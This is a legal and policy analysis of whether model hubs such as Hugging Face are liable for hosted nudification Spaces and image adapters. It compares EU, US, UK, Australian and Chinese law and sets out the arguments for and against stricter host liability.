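Hugging Face does more than store a file when it runs a Space on its computers, but it doesn't necessarily lose its protection from liability. The DSA counts cloud computing as hosting, and a company that rents out servers isn't normally responsible for every program its customers run. The Court of Justice has withheld protection from companies whose active role gives them knowledge of, or control over, the content. It hasn't treated automatic ranking and search alone as enough to lose protection.

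Hugging Face could argue that the Space's owner wrote the app, the visitor wrote the request and its own machines only followed instructions. But the company provides the computers, can see which Spaces are popular and can switch them off. The argument that it is responsible becomes much stronger once it has been notified of a problem. AI Forensics shared its findings about undressing Spaces with Hugging Face before publishing them, though the company would still need to know which Spaces they concerned. The AI Forensics report expressly offers no legal assessment.

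According to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hugging Face has said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. This may be true if the claim covers every Space, since Space owners can run almost any code. It is less convincing for the popular image-editing Spaces, most of which use the same toolkit and accept requests in a standard form. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on it.

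### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 to amend the AI Act did not ban AI models that generate sexual deepfakes. Its commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had thought that existing laws, starting with the DSA, already partly addressed the problem, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that national governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March 2026, and that the European Parliament added its own. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the change because the DSA mainly addresses how such pictures spread, not how people make them.

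The European Union adopted the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 8 July 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Companies had until 2 December to comply with this ban. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

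The regulation's introduction explains that a provider, meaning whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name, can break the ban in two ways:

1. The provider offers a system intended to make such material.
2. The provider offers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, without reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second route covers general image editors as well as apps advertised for undressing people. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. They must also withstand foreseeable workarounds that require no significant technical change to the system, so a filter that users can bypass by rewording a request would probably fail this test.

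The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, or realistic ones that leave the intimate parts hidden, so an app that puts a real woman in a bikini may be lawful under this rule. Someone who makes fake nudes at home may also fall outside the ban on *use*, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. That person may still break criminal law or owe the woman depicted damages, and the regulation leaves such remedies intact.

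### Does the ban reach hosts?

The AI Act regulates *systems* and treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become one. A Space has an interface. An adapter on its own does nothing. Applied to a hub, the distinction gives roughly these results:

| Item | Likely position of the person who offers it |
|---|---|
| A Space advertised for undressing people without consent | Banned |
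| A general image-editing Space that readily undresses people and has no filter | Banned |
| The same Space with adequate safeguards | Allowed |
| An adapter of a real woman, offered only as a file | Unclear, because the file may not be a system |
| A chat model that writes slurs or malware | Outside this ban |

The regulation's introduction mentions open-source releases when it explains which corrections a provider can reasonably make, so releasing files openly doesn't fully free a provider from responsibility. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), someone who removes an open model's safeguards counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. That is fair to the original developer, but enforcement then depends on finding an uploader who may have given only a username.

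The host usually isn't the provider, because it neither developed the Space nor offers it under its own name. It also doesn't use the Space to make fake nudes. The ban therefore seems to apply directly to Hugging Face only for systems the company itself provides. According to the introduction, providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a platform, are expected to follow up misuse. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes a similar expectation in the Commission's earlier guidelines. Both expectations concern the provider's own platform, so applying them to a hub full of other people's apps would require further argument.

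The ban still affects hosts indirectly. Now that an undressing Space is an illegal product, a precise complaint about one should make the host aware that it is hosting something illegal, which removes its protection under the DSA. This is an improvement on July 2025, when Hugging Face could have treated the same complaint as a matter of its own policy. The Next Web objects that such bans target the app while the underlying model stays on the hub. This is largely true for downloadable files, but less so for Spaces, where the hub also hosts the app.

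The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For larger companies, the higher figure applies. If Hugging Face counted as a provider, its limit would be €35 million, because 7% of its roughly $150 million turnover is less than that. Once Nvidia owns it, the limit could be far higher, at 7% of the whole group's turnover.

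National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court. On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps, but it did not name Hugging Face. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and would be a good place to settle whether an adapter is a system and what a hub has to do.

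### The French referral

In July 2026 France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, to Arcom, the French media regulator, and to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that she acted after learning of AI Forensics' findings. The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). No result appears to have become public by early December.

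According to Vie publique, each EU country supervises the online services that have their main EU establishment or legal representative there, and France has given most of that work to Arcom. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, so Arcom may well be responsible for it. But when a complaint goes to three bodies at once, each can easily wait for the others to act.

### The United States

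American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Unlike in the EU, the host generally keeps this protection even after it learns the material is harmful. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to claims about a fraudulent app in Apple's store, which suggests that a hub storing somebody else's model also has a good defence.

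Hugging Face's legal protection is less clear for Spaces, because a website loses protection for content that it helped to create. Hugging Face's computers generate the pictures in a Space, but other people supply the model and the requests. A judge could reasonably regard the company as the provider of a neutral tool or as a contributor to the content.

Section 230 also has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a newsreader whose photograph appeared in dating advertisements persuaded one appeals court that a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's image counts as intellectual property. Another appeals court reads the intellectual property exception more narrowly. If someone trains an adapter to reproduce a woman's face, she might therefore be able to sue the host in one part of the country but not in another, and she would probably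 have to show a commercial use.

The Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms built around users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement would cover sexual sample pictures on a model's page if the hub counts as such a platform.

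It is doubtful that the act covers the adapter. The act relies on a definition that includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", which Congress wrote with ordinary image files in mind. An adapter can produce thousands of different pictures, but only with a base model and a request, so it looks more like equipment than an image. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and the act gives victims no new right to sue a platform that is slow to comply.

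Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, sent the committee's letter to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026 and asked for answers by 20 August. She asked what the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside supplier each do to prevent misuse. She also asked how a person can report that a tool was used to make intimate images of them, and how many tools the company had removed. A court would need these facts to divide responsibility, but a senator's letter doesn't oblige the company to provide them.

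### Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom has gone further towards banning the tools themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The definition covered electronic information as well as programs, so an adapter could qualify. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone had used the tool. The offence also avoids much of the argument about whether a model contains a picture. An ordinary image model wouldn't meet the definition just because someone could misuse it.

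*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) says British rules now require removal within 48 hours when the victim is an adult. The Next Web reported in July that the government also planned to ban nudification apps by the end of the year.

Australia has a binding industry standard, in effect since December 2024, that regulates "model distribution platforms" as their own category. The standard is the background to the changes that eSafety, the regulator, obtained in Hugging Face's terms. eSafety can seek a fine without proving that a particular model led to a particular crime.

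The standard covers child abuse, terrorism and other extreme material, but not fake nudes of adults. A separate Australian scheme lets eSafety order the removal of intimate images, but it is also poorly suited to adapters.

### The Ultraman ruling

Courts have seldom ruled on hubs. The best-known case comes from Hangzhou, China, where a company let users train, share and run LoRA adapters. Some of the adapters generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the holder of the Chinese rights sued. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the company hadn't itself copied Ultraman but had contributed to its users' infringement. The court ordered it to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000, and a higher court upheld the ruling that December.

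The company lost because it *should* have known. Ultraman is famous, the adapters were easy to see on the site, and the company earned money from the service and could have taken simple precautions. This test is stricter than asking whether anyone had sent a notice. By the same reasoning, a host could hardly claim ignorance of an adapter whose name included a film star's name and the word "nude". The reasoning would help an unknown woman much less, because moderators would not recognise her face.

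The ruling is not binding outside China, and it concerned a company that also trained and ran the adapters. But it shows that a court can hold a hub partly responsible without making it liable for everything users upload.

### For and against stronger liability

One argument for making hosts more liable is that a host can remove a file within minutes, whereas a victim may never learn the uploader's name. Shultz and colleagues object that EU rules mostly apply after the harm and leave victims to find the material themselves. They want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have a duty to take care before harm occurs. They also recommend liability for failing to prevent abuse, following a British example.

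The researchers studied websites rather than model hubs. They searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the others appeared in old search results or on pages that put a politician's name beside links to an undressing tool. The study makes a good case that reporting alone protects these women poorly, but it doesn't show that stricter rules for model hubs would help, since most of the harm was on small sites, often run from abroad.

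The main objection is that a frightened host deletes too much. Suppose a host expects a model to lead to a successful lawsuit with probability p, costing D, while keeping the model online is worth v to the host. If the host thinks only of money, it will remove the model whenever

p × D > v

If a lawsuit costs a host $50,000 and a free model brings in $5, the host should, on financial grounds, delete any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit. Hardly any general image model would be safe enough to keep. The calculation leaves out the benefit to the thousands of people who use the model innocently, because the host receives none of it.

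Small hubs would have the most trouble. Hugging Face could pay for lawyers and a dozen moderators, but a hub with five employees might have to stop accepting uploads from strangers. Köver reports a related warning from AlgorithmWatch that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse of an open model would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large corporations.

Research models are especially at risk of deletion, because a host worried about lawsuits has little reason to read an ethics statement like Young's when deleting the models is easier. The introduction to the EU ban recognises legitimate testing of whether a system can produce child abuse material, where national law allows it. A university that wants to host a slur generator for people who build filters has no comparable assurance.

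These objections count heavily against strict liability, under which a host pays even if it did nothing careless. They have less force against a duty to act on precise complaints and to filter the image Spaces that run on the host's own machines. A host can act on complaints without predicting anything. Filtering would cost money, but the host could start with the most popular Spaces, and researchers could still download the weights. Legislators could give small hubs longer deadlines or exempt them from routine filtering, while still requiring them to remove an adapter when the woman it depicts complains.
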